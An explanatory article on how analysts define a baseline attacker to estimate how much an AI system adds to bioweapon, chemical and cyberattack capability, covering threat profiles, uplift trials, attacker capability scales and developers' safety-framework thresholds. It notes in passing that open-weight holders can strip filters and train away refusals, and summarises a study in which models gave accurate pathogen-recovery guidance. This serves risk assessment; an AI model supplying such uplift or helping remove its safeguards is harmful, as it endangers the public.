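# Modelling a baseline attacker to estimate how much an AI system adds to an adversary's capability

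## What a baseline attacker is and why an estimate needs one

A baseline attacker is the person or group whose abilities an analyst takes as the starting point when estimating how much an AI system adds to the danger of an attack. The analyst works out what this attacker could do with and without the system, and attributes the difference, which researchers call *uplift*, to the system. Most of the systems that prompt such estimates are built on large language models, which are software trained on huge quantities of text that can answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without help. The estimates mainly concern biological and chemical weapons and intrusions into computer networks.

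Somebody who claims that a new model helps people attack may well be right, but hasn't said how much it helps. A university library helps people attack too. Anyone who wants to estimate the amount, or check somebody else's estimate, first has to specify who the attacker is, which tools the attacker already has, what task the attacker attempts, how to measure success, and which AI system the attacker gets.

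### What an uplift claim has to fix

Security analysts call anyone who might try to cause the harm a *threat actor*. A *threat model* describes who that actor is, what they want and how they could get it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance for developers, uses a "threat profile" with four parts: the malicious task, the actor, the way the actor would use the model, and the mechanism by which harm would follow. One capability can belong to several profiles. A criminal gang and a national intelligence service could both use software that finds security holes automatically, but the intelligence service probably already employs people to find them. Actors differ in skill, money, time and purpose, and a label such as "hacker" doesn't specify any of these.

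Attackers already have access to search engines, textbooks, published research, ordinary software and several generations of older AI models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to assess a new model against such alternatives, including existing models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. Both choices are defensible, but they measure different things. The same model can provide a large uplift compared with a search engine and almost none compared with last year's model.

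The task matters because an attack is usually an *attack chain*, a sequence of steps that must all succeed, and as the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out, a model may help with only some of them. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of passing the first step, a 90% chance of then passing the second, and a 2.5% chance of passing the third after reaching it. Multiplying these invented figures gives about a 2% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an AI system makes the first step certain, the total rises only to 2.25%. If it doubles the chance at the third step, the total doubles to about 4%. The third step is the *bottleneck*, the place where this attacker usually fails, and a strong test result on the first step is almost no evidence that the model helps there. For many physical attacks, the bottleneck may be obtaining materials or equipment, which a model cannot supply.

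The estimate also needs a measure of success. A study might count correct answers to written questions, laboratory procedures completed, hours saved or whole attacks carried through. Results on one of these measures cannot be converted into results on another. For example, someone who correctly answers twice as many questions about a virus is not necessarily twice as likely to succeed in growing it.

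A model's name does not fully specify the AI system either, because the model may be used with or without *safeguards*, which are measures against misuse such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or running filters that block them. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, an attacker has to get past these safeguards. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that whoever has the weights can disable the filters and train the model to stop refusing, without the developer seeing it. Testing an open-weight model with its refusals intact may therefore understate how much it offers a determined attacker.

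Amazon's safety policy sets a threshold at AI that provides "material uplift", beyond other publicly available research or tools, enabling a "non-subject matter expert" to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This makes the task clear and the tools roughly clear. The actor is vaguer, since a chemistry graduate and a school leaver could both count as non-experts in virology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also objects that Amazon never defines "material", so even a perfect study could not show whether a model had met the threshold. Zhang reviewed the published policies of twelve developers and found that some describe the attacker in detail, some offer only labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some, including those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, describe no attacker at all.

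### Comparing the same attacker with and without AI

The *counterfactual* is what the attacker would have achieved without the system. Researchers cannot observe it for someone who has used the system, because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once. Instead, they can run a *randomised controlled trial*, in which they randomly assign participants either to a group that has the AI system or to a *control group* that works without it, and then compare the results. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so the control group can stand in for the baseline attacker.

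How well a trial's control group represents a baseline attacker depends on who is in it and what they may use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such trials. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, they list a control condition that fails to represent the relevant counterfactual as one threat to a study's validity. Volunteers recruited through a university, for example, are not terrorists. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that an organisation may be unable to reproduce a malicious actor's time, resources or niche expertise, and that a realistic imitation may itself be dangerous or unethical.

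The term *uplift* is used too loosely. It suggests an improvement, but a trial can find that access to AI makes no difference or makes people perform worse, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that organisations mean different things by the word. RAND, an American research institute, has used it for any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, defined it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no people in the comparison.

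Some researchers use "baseline" to mean the control group, while others use it to mean a test that the same participants took before they got the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that the two are not equivalent. People may do better on the second test simply because they learned from the first, and only a control group shows how much they would have improved without the AI.

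### A small example

Imagine two attackers, a beginner and a specialist, who each get the same AI system for the same task. The figures are invented.

| Attacker | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2% | 4% | 2.0 | 2 percentage points | 20 |
| Specialist | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 percentage points | 200 |

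The system helped the beginner more if we compare ratios, because the beginner's chances doubled, but it helped the specialist more if we compare differences, because the specialist gained ten times as many percentage points. Someone writing a press release could truthfully lead with either result. Even for the beginner alone, "the model doubles an attacker's chances" and "the model adds two percentage points" are both accurate, so an uplift figure is close to useless without its measure and its starting point.

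The table also shows two kinds of risk. *Absolute risk* is the total risk with the system available, here the 60% success rate of the specialist with AI. *Marginal risk* is the part that the system adds over a stated baseline, here 20 percentage points. An attacker who succeeds 95% of the time with or without AI poses a very large absolute risk but no marginal risk, so withholding the model from that attacker would not reduce the risk. A small marginal risk can still matter, because increases compound across releases. If each of ten successive models raises the chance of an attack by 10% relative to the previous model, the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high as it was at the start, even though no single increase looked alarming.

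Murray and colleagues estimate harm from four quantities: how many actors attempt this kind of attack, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The table covers only the third, so these figures are not yet an estimate of harm. If each actor tries once, ten thousand beginners would produce 200 extra successes and a hundred specialists would produce 20, so the number of actors can reverse the ranking again.

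Small chances of success are also hard to measure. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, which ranged from biology to software engineering, had a median of 110 participants. If 110 beginners were split into two equal groups, the table predicts about one success in the control group and two in the AI group. Nobody could tell that difference from luck, so the trial would miss a real doubling in the beginners' chance of success. For 110 specialists, the table predicts 22 successes in the control group and 33 in the AI group, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

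### Who relies on the estimates

Developers use estimates of uplift to decide whether and how to release a model. Many have published policies that Zhang describes as nested if-then commitments, under which a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold applies safeguards chosen in advance, restricts access, or withholds the model from public release. His example of withholding a model is Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos over cybersecurity concerns. Government institutes also commission studies. The UK AI Security Institute paid for RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a trial of what AI access does for people less skilled than expert offensive researchers. Some laws also cover evaluations, though in general terms that don't mention uplift. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of the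 most capable models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations.

A wrong baseline distorts these decisions. Suppose beginners succeed 4% of the time with a model, and the developer believes they would succeed 2% of the time without it. If the true rate without it is also 4%, the model adds nothing, and any restrictions burden biologists and network defenders without improving safety. If the true rate is 0.5%, the model has multiplied their chances by eight, but the developer thinks it has only doubled them.

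Of the two errors, being too lax is harder to correct. A developer that has been too strict can loosen its rules later. One that has been too lax with a hosted model can add filters or close accounts, but it can't undo an attack that has already happened. If it has released the model's weights openly, it can't recall the copies either. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving a *margin of safety*, a buffer between the risk the developer estimates before release and the risk the model actually poses in use, and making it larger where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. This is sensible, but the margin protects less than it appears to when the baseline is badly chosen, because if the study recruited the wrong people, nobody knows how large the margin should be.

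### The human baseline of a benchmark

Many reports on AI models also use "baseline" in another sense. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for AI systems, and its *human baseline* is the score that people get on the same test. The score shows how hard the test is and lets readers compare a model with, say, a practising virologist. It does not describe an attacker, and the people who took the test may differ from one in training, time, tools or intent.

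A human baseline also compares a person to a machine, whereas an uplift estimate compares a person using the machine to the same sort of person working without it. No amount of the first kind of evidence can substitute for the second. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the general point that a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks.

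The same test score can be compatible with a large uplift for one attacker and none for another. In OpenAI's tests before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Zhang reports, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The test doesn't measure whether a beginner would know which question to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand, so the score doesn't show that anyone with the model is now nearly an expert. The model may add nothing for attackers who are experts in that very subject or have one in their group, but that conclusion doesn't extend to other attackers.

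Human baselines are still useful in threat modelling. If experts do poorly on a task, a beginner working alone will probably fail it, so an analyst can give the baseline attacker a low chance of success. The analyst also has to check what the experts were allowed to use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* observes that many developers' thresholds refer to human or expert-level performance without specifying whether the humans had AI help.

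## Describing an attacker by skill, resources, time and purpose

Zhang imagines two attackers whom a careless analyst might both call "moderately capable". One is a graduate researcher in microbiology who has turned to extremism, works alone and has almost no money. The other is a group of five criminals who have funds and attack software but know little about their targets. An AI model that fills gaps in knowledge would help the criminals a good deal but do little for the researcher, who already knows the field and is more likely to fail at planning and logistics.

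Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. These are all capacities, so to work out what an attacker would actually do, an analyst also needs to know how close the attacker is to the target, how much the attacker minds being caught, and what the attack is for.

### What each attribute changes in an attack chain

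Formal knowledge, the kind taught in lectures and textbooks, helps an attacker most at the start, when choosing a method and planning the work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) splits a biological attack into six stages and names the main barrier at each. At the planning stage, the barrier is information. Obtaining materials and delivering the weapon are mainly physical problems. For two laboratory stages in between, the barrier is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot easily put into words. Someone with a doctorate might therefore plan an attack very well and still fail at the laboratory work.

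Unlike the other kinds of skill, skill with AI systems has no effect on the baseline in biology. A person who can retrain a language model is no better at laboratory work without one. But this skill determines how much the person gets out of the model, so an analyst who ignores it can estimate the baseline correctly and still get the uplift wrong. Zhang's scale for this skill runs from people who type questions into a chat window, through people who run models on their own machines and build software around them, to people who alter the weights.

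Zhang separates equipment, which the attacker already controls, from money, which the attacker could use to get more. A university researcher may have access to an expensive laboratory but only a few hundred dollars to spend. Analysts often judge an attack by its cost, which can mislead when the attacker is a state. A way to break into the Chrome browser may cost $500,000, but RAND points out that a state that already maintains such tools pays far less for each further operation. Money also buys computing power. Zhang cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that AI systems succeed at more cyber tasks when they are allowed to process more text, so a test run on a small budget understates what a rich attacker would get.

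A team can divide the work so each member only has to be good at part of it, while a lone attacker has to be at least passable at every step. Zhang's scale starts with one to four people who do everything themselves and ends with institutions of a hundred or more people, whose knowledge survives the loss of any member. A large team can also run several lines of work at once, but it has more people who might talk to the police, a risk that matters a great deal to some attackers.

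More time lets an attacker make more attempts. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing a difficult step on each independent try. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A more skilled attacker with twice the chance per try, but time for only one try, would have just a 20% chance. This calculation applies only when the attacker can try again after failing. A spoiled laboratory culture delays the attacker by some days, but a clumsy intrusion may alert the defenders and end the attempt.

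Access to the target can remove steps, since an employee with a valid password doesn't have to break in. Attackers also need access to the AI system, which some can get more easily than others. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative figures for a model in which a developer that vets its customers lets in about 1% of low-skilled attackers but nearly all state operatives, who can pose as legitimate users.

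Which steps belong in the attack chain depends on how willing the attacker is to be caught. A criminal group that hopes to strike again next month needs an escape plan, while somebody who expects to die in the attack does not. An intelligence service may drop an operation that would succeed but reveal who was behind it. RAND accounts for this by judging an attack feasible only if the attacker is able to exploit a weakness and willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks.

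An attacker's purpose determines where the attack chain ends. An extortionist who locks up a company's files still has to get paid, while a saboteur can stop once the files are gone. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does not treat intent as a separate dimension, on the grounds that the type of attacker and the method of attack reveal it. That holds well enough for ransomware but less well for password theft, because the thief could sell the password, use it for spying or use it to shut down a factory.

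### From attributes to levels

Most analysts combine eight or nine attributes into levels so that they don't have to carry each one through every calculation. The best-known scale in AI policy, from RAND's 2024 report on protecting AI model weights from theft, has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5.

| Level | Name | Whose operations belong here |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Many hobbyist hackers, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
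| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | Many professional hackers working alone, and capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | World-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Capable state agencies on ordinary business |
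| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, on the operations that matter most to them |

The levels are far apart. OC2 corresponds roughly to one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. OC5 corresponds to about 1,000 state-backed people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation.

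RAND's levels describe operations, so the same group can fall under more than one level. A capable hacker group belongs in OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable and may belong in OC3 when it makes a serious effort against one company. This suits defenders, because a company protecting its model weights needs to know how much effort an attacker will put into stealing them, and the size of the attacker's whole organisation is only a rough guide to that.

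Uplift estimates, however, usually start from an attacker. Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, apply the scale to attackers by defining an "OC3 actor" as one that would perform OC3 operations at most. The label sets only an upper limit, so an OC5 actor can still send crude phishing emails when those are enough.

Anterola and colleagues built their own scale, AT1 to AT5, for "attacker tier". RAND's scale was meant for people who break into AI companies, while Anterola and colleagues wanted to describe people who use AI against other victims, so they changed the resources and capabilities at each level. AT1 covers low-skilled attackers who work in bulk, for example by phishing for passwords. AT3 covers ransomware attacks on large firms, and AT5 covers operations by states. They warn readers not to equate AT levels with RAND's OC levels, but the warning is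 hard to follow because they take an AT3 attacker's chance of success at each step from an OC3 scenario by Murray and colleagues, and they expand "OC" as "offensive cyber", which is not RAND's term.

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, evaluators score an attack on five factors: the time it takes, the expertise it requires, the equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how hard the product is to access. They add up the points to get a level, from "basic" (0 to 9 points) through "enhanced-basic", "moderate" and "high" to "beyond high" (25 or more).

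A hypothetical attacker shows how far two such schemes can disagree. The attacker is one person who is proficient in computer security and has $10,000, ordinary equipment, public information, and a copy of the target software to experiment on at home. If this person has four weeks, both schemes rank them near the bottom. They fit RAND's description of OC2 almost word for word, and the Common Criteria give them 3 points for proficiency and 4 for up to a month's work, for a total of 7, or "basic".

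If the same person has seven months, the points for time rise from 4 to 19, the total rises to 22, and the attack counts as "high". On RAND's scale the attacker has more time than OC2 allows but is still one person with $10,000, far short of a crime syndicate. The Common Criteria give time a lot of weight and have no points for money as such, whereas budget and headcount are central to RAND's levels. Which scheme is more accurate depends on the attack. Months of working alone may well uncover a flaw in a piece of software, but they won't help much with an operation that needs people in three cities. In Zhang's scheme only the entry for time would change, and there would be no overall level because he doesn't add his attributes together.

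In 2013 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, sorted cyber attackers into six tiers by what they can do with vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder in. Attackers in tiers I and II exploit known vulnerabilities, those in tiers III and IV discover new ones, and those in tiers V and VI can create them, for instance by tampering with a product before anyone buys it. Because the tiers are based on type of ability, two attackers with very different budgets can be in the same tier.

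Nuclear security relies on a *design basis threat*, a description of the intruders and insiders that a site's defences must be able to defeat. The authorities set it before anyone tests the guards. Zhang wants evaluators of AI models to specify the attacker before the study begins too, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance. Otherwise a developer could respond to an unwelcome result by deciding that the study had assumed an unrealistically skilled attacker.

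### The attackers in developers' safety frameworks

The safety frameworks of the leading AI developers describe attackers much more briefly. Zhang and Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of April 2026. The attackers below are from each framework's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, or its only threshold in Google DeepMind's case.

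| Developer | The attacker | Attributes fixed | Attributes left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Some formal knowledge | Practical skill, money, equipment, team size, time |
| Anthropic | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science or engineering degrees | Some formal knowledge | Practical skill, money, equipment, size of the group, time |
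| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | Resources, without figures | Formal knowledge, practical skill, team size, time |

Even OpenAI and Anthropic, whose descriptions use similar wording, could recruit quite different people for a trial. A civil engineer has the kind of degree that Anthropic mentions, but hardly a "relevant" background for growing a virus. A former laboratory technician without a degree might fit OpenAI's definition better, and would probably be much more useful in the lab. None of the three descriptions specifies how long the attacker keeps trying, which by the arithmetic above can matter more than skill.

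Anterola and colleagues argue that all three developers have roughly the same attacker in mind. They call this attacker BA1, a novice with basic scientific training, which is the lowest step on a four-step scale. The higher steps are semi-skilled people at master's level (BA2), expert teams with doctorates and laboratory access (BA3) and state programmes (BA4). For Google DeepMind, they infer the attacker's expertise from the phrase "low to medium resourced". That inference is weak because someone with few resources can still be highly trained, such as a retired virologist. Anterola and colleagues concede that the agreement between the developers is only a matter of wording.

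The upper thresholds differ more. Anthropic's example is "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", OpenAI's is "an expert", and Google DeepMind has no second biological threshold. A single expert may lack money, colleagues and a laboratory, so a model could greatly help Anthropic's team but be useless to OpenAI's expert, or the reverse.

For computer intrusions, the thresholds barely describe the attacker. OpenAI's refer to what the model can do against "reasonably hardened targets", Google DeepMind's refer to uplift in "high impact cyber attacks", and Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold. Even a short description can be more specific. Zhang quotes a 2024 policy from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, which describes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. People may disagree with that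 choice, but an evaluator could design a test around it.

### Attackers who fit no level

Many plausible attackers don't fit into levels, because levels are defined as if people with more skill also had more money, more colleagues and better equipment.

A scale based on budget overrates a rich group that lacks skill. Zhang puts the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which cost about $69 million in today's money, in his top financial tier, alongside states. A rich group can buy equipment and hire scientists, but it can't as easily buy the judgement to tell competent scientists from merely confident ones, or guarantee that new recruits will keep quiet. An AI system might help such a group most by checking the work of the people it has hired, and a test of factual knowledge wouldn't measure that help.

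A skilled person without a laboratory has the opposite problem. Zhang's extremist researcher can use a shared university laboratory, but without it would get stuck at a physical step that a language model cannot perform. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, gives two reasons this barrier might weaken. Outsourcing, laboratory automation and community laboratories may make equipment easier to obtain, and some kinds of knowledge help an attacker get around obstacles to obtaining it. Both reasons are sound, but an analyst still has to decide how high the barrier is for this attacker today.

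When a novice hires help, it is unclear whose skill to count. If a beginner rents ransomware from its developer, one analyst may call the attacker unskilled with good tools, while another may treat the renter and the developer as one skilled team. The choice changes the baseline, because the skilled team would succeed fairly often without AI. Hired help is normal in computer crime. In one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, for example, OC2 attackers buy stolen passwords. In biology, the helper might be a commercial laboratory that doesn't know what it is helping with. A sensible rule is to count anything the attacker could obtain without AI as the attacker's own, and to include the chance that the supplier refuses or calls the police.

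Insiders are the hardest attackers to assign to a level. A disgruntled employee may have no budget, team or hacking skill, yet RAND puts such a person in OC3 with world-renowned criminal groups. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the theft of research ideas. Experts in that study rated attacks that exploit people and sloppy procedures as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5, so an attacker's level predicts very little when the weak point is a talkative employee.

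Even a careful analyst can misclassify an attacker. Zhang rates his extremist researcher at the second level of AI skill, which he defines as running models on one's own equipment, but he describes someone with little experience beyond ordinary chat programs. He gives the five criminals "dedicated" infrastructure, which he defines as owned by the attacker, and then says that they rent it. These slips suggest that two evaluators using the scheme separately would often disagree. They don't undermine the scheme, though, and readers can spot them only because Zhang wrote his definitions down.

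Analysts may also mean quite different people by a "typical" attacker. RAND scores each method of attack by the member of a category who is best at it. This is prudent for a defender, who has to stop the best attacker as well as the average one. But the best OC3 attacker for stealing a document may be an employee, while the best for writing malicious software may be a crime syndicate. An analyst who combines these scores into an attack chain assumes an attacker with both the employee's access and the syndicate's programmers, who may not exist.

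Using the average attacker as the baseline can hide the effect of an AI system. Suppose that an attack requires 10 units of capability and that four groups want to carry it out, with 2, 3, 9 and 14 units. An AI system adds 2 units to each. The average rises from 7 units to 9, which is still too low, so an analyst who studies only the average concludes that nothing has changed. The group with 14 units would have succeeded anyway. The system changes the outcome only for the group with 9 units, which now succeeds where it would have failed. Real capability can't be measured on a single scale, and success is a matter of probability, but the example shows why an evaluator should look for attackers who are just short of success. These attackers are difficult to find, because a group that nearly managed an attack has good reason to keep it secret.

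### Whether tacit knowledge keeps novices out

In biology, which attackers fall just short of success depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Zhang draws on the sociologist Harry Collins, who distinguished several kinds. Some tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, such as a trick that a laboratory left out of its published methods. Some is bodily, like a surgeon's touch, and some belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argued in 2014 that a lack of tacit knowledge was a binding constraint on them. If she is right, a novice with perfect instructions will usually still fail, and so may a scientist who knows the theory but has never done this kind of work.

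Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that safety assessments underestimate what AI models can contribute because they wrongly assume that a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They also review attempts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and conclude that language models can put into words what a weapons project needs to get right. They questioned three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. RAND published a later version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in December 2025. It concludes that such models can already guide motivated users to develop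 biological weapons.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can complete a long and dangerous technical project from written sources. It shows less about biology, because explosives don't have to be kept alive and a chemist can often tell quickly whether a reaction has worked. People also remember this case because he succeeded. To estimate how often amateurs succeed, we would need to know how many tried something similar and gave up.

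The conversations with the models have a different weakness. They are evidence that the models can produce correct instructions, but people who believe in the tacit barrier deny that a novice could carry out even correct instructions. Brent and McKelvey would presumably answer that a model does more than a printed protocol, since a user can describe what went wrong and ask for help. That is a real advantage, but only if the novice notices the problem and can describe it.

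Part of the disagreement may come from using "tacit knowledge" to mean several things. *The WMDP Benchmark* includes the ability to troubleshoot experiments among the "types of tacit knowledge" that its written questions test. If the question and its correct answer can be written down, the knowledge was only unwritten, and a language model could have learned it from text. Brent and McKelvey's argument is strong for unwritten knowledge but much weaker for bodily skill, so how far it applies to a given weapon depends on which of the two the hardest step requires. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, takes a position in between. It says that experience used to be a barrier, and that language models can now help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge".

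The Belfer Center's position and that of Brent and McKelvey imply different baselines. If lack of experience stopped novices, their chance of success without AI was close to zero, and a model that replaces experience could add a great deal. If written instructions were enough, a determined novice with a good library already had a fair chance, and the model adds only help with finding, assembling and correcting them. Evidence that novices need little tacit knowledge therefore raises the estimate of the absolute risk they pose, but may reduce the share due to AI. Trials in which novices do laboratory work, some with a chatbot and some without, are much better evidence of which position is right than accurate answers from a chatbot, which cannot settle the question.

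## Which tools the baseline attacker already has

Two analysts who agree about an attacker's training, budget and patience can still disagree about the uplift because they make different assumptions about the attacker's software. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) describes two ways of choosing that software. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing the attacker only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

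Much of the thinking behind both comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on the dispute over open-weight releases. They proposed that anyone claiming a risk should first describe the threat, the risk without open models and the existing defences, and then present evidence of added risk. They judged the existing research on several kinds of misuse insufficient to say how large the added risk was.

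*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to companies' safety limits. It generally prefers limits on the added risk where a danger predates AI, as cyberattacks do. But it points out that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own systems or only its competitors'.

### One model measured against six baselines

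Suppose a certain kind of attacker succeeds in 12% of attempts with a new model, and the developer has decided not to release any model that adds more than 5 percentage points to the success rate. The figures below are invented, and only the tools change from row to row.

| What the attacker has without the new model | Success without it | Points added | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 2% | 10 | No |
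| Today's tools, but no AI | 3% | 9 | No |
| Today's tools and the best open-weight model | 8% | 4 | Yes |
| Today's tools and the developer's previous model | 10% | 2 | Yes |
| Today's tools and one particular competitor's model | 11% | 1 | Yes |
| Today's tools and the best model anyone can get | 12% | 0 | Yes |

The model adds either ten points or nothing, depending on which tools the evaluator assumes the baseline attacker already has. That choice can also affect whether the developer releases the model, but many reports don't mention it.

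An attacker with today's non-AI tools may be slightly more capable than one with the tools of 2021, because laboratory services may have become cheaper and ordinary software better. An analyst who uses the 2021 baseline would credit that improvement to the new model. A date can also leave it unclear whether the baseline includes AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so "the technology of 2023" may or may not include a capable chatbot, depending on the month.

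Developers find it convenient to compare a new model with its predecessor because they have both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main comparison model. Such a comparison shows the developer's progress, but attackers can also use other developers' models. If a competitor's model already helped them more than the predecessor did, the comparison overstates what the new model adds.

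Open-weight models need separate treatment because they raise the baseline permanently. If a company withdraws a hosted model or tightens its filters, the baseline falls again, but attackers can keep using weights they have already copied. A weak open-weight model with its refusals removed may also help the attacker more than a stronger hosted model that refuses.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer about to release a model wants to know how much the release will change the risk. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer estimates the risk if it does not deploy its assistant, and subtracts that from its estimate of the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place. This amounts to a post-AI baseline, because other developers' AI products would still be available without the deployment. A government that wants to know how much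 more dangerous AI has made the world needs a pre-AI baseline.

Most studies have used a baseline closer to the pre-AI one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that uplift studies on weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model, explicitly or implicitly, with what people can find through internet searches. It suggests that comparing a new language model with other available ones could be valuable for estimating the marginal risk of releasing the new model.

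### The wording of developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are the most explicit about tools. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes clauses from four other companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, summarised their approaches in June 2025.

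| Developer and version | Tools in the baseline | Whether other companies' models count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "tools available in 2021", for biology and chemistry | Yes, when judging whether safeguards suffice |
| Google, April 2026 | "a baseline without generative AI", for misuse thresholds | Yes, when judging the remaining risk and the security needed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A fixed 2023 baseline, for the first assessment of a model | Yes, as a possible reason to lower safeguards |
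| Meta, February 2025 | Whatever exists apart from "this particular model" | Yes, by implication |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "currently available tools and information" | Open-weight models do |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | Not stated |

OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". It also refers to 2021 in its test for which dangers to track. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without the most advanced AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, keeps the 2021 wording. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach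 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the older framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September, still applied the existing version to its Astra model.

OpenAI doesn't specify a baseline year for computer intrusions. Its "High" threshold covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, and "existing" could refer to any date. If attackers can already get past a bottleneck with last year's models, it no longer exists, so a new model can't remove it. The higher "Critical" threshold, which Astra crossed, doesn't depend on a baseline year because it concerns what a model can do against well-protected systems without human guidance.

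OpenAI's 2026 document places a model in the lowest of three tiers for weapons if it offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", but gives no date for that comparison. The 2021 baseline applies only to the middle tier. If public information now includes what people can learn from open-weight models, a model could fit both tiers because it offers little beyond public information but a great deal beyond the tools of 2021.

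Google defines its baseline in a footnote that covers its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The footnote's phrase "without generative AI" doesn't specify which tools the attacker still has. Search engines now often show AI-written summaries above the results, so a control group barred from AI would have to search without those summaries. Some specialist tools for designing proteins are also generative models.

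OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use two baselines. They first compare a model with a world that has little or no AI to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need safeguards. They then take other companies' models into account when deciding how strong the safeguards must be. Google reasons that "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI has its safety advisers review the "baseline risk from other deployments". The standard for release can therefore change as other companies' models change, even if the capability threshold is tied to a fixed date.

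Google's example concerns another company's public model, and OpenAI's review covers only deployments by others. This partly answers the question in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* of whose systems count towards the baseline, because neither company uses its own earlier release to justify the next one.

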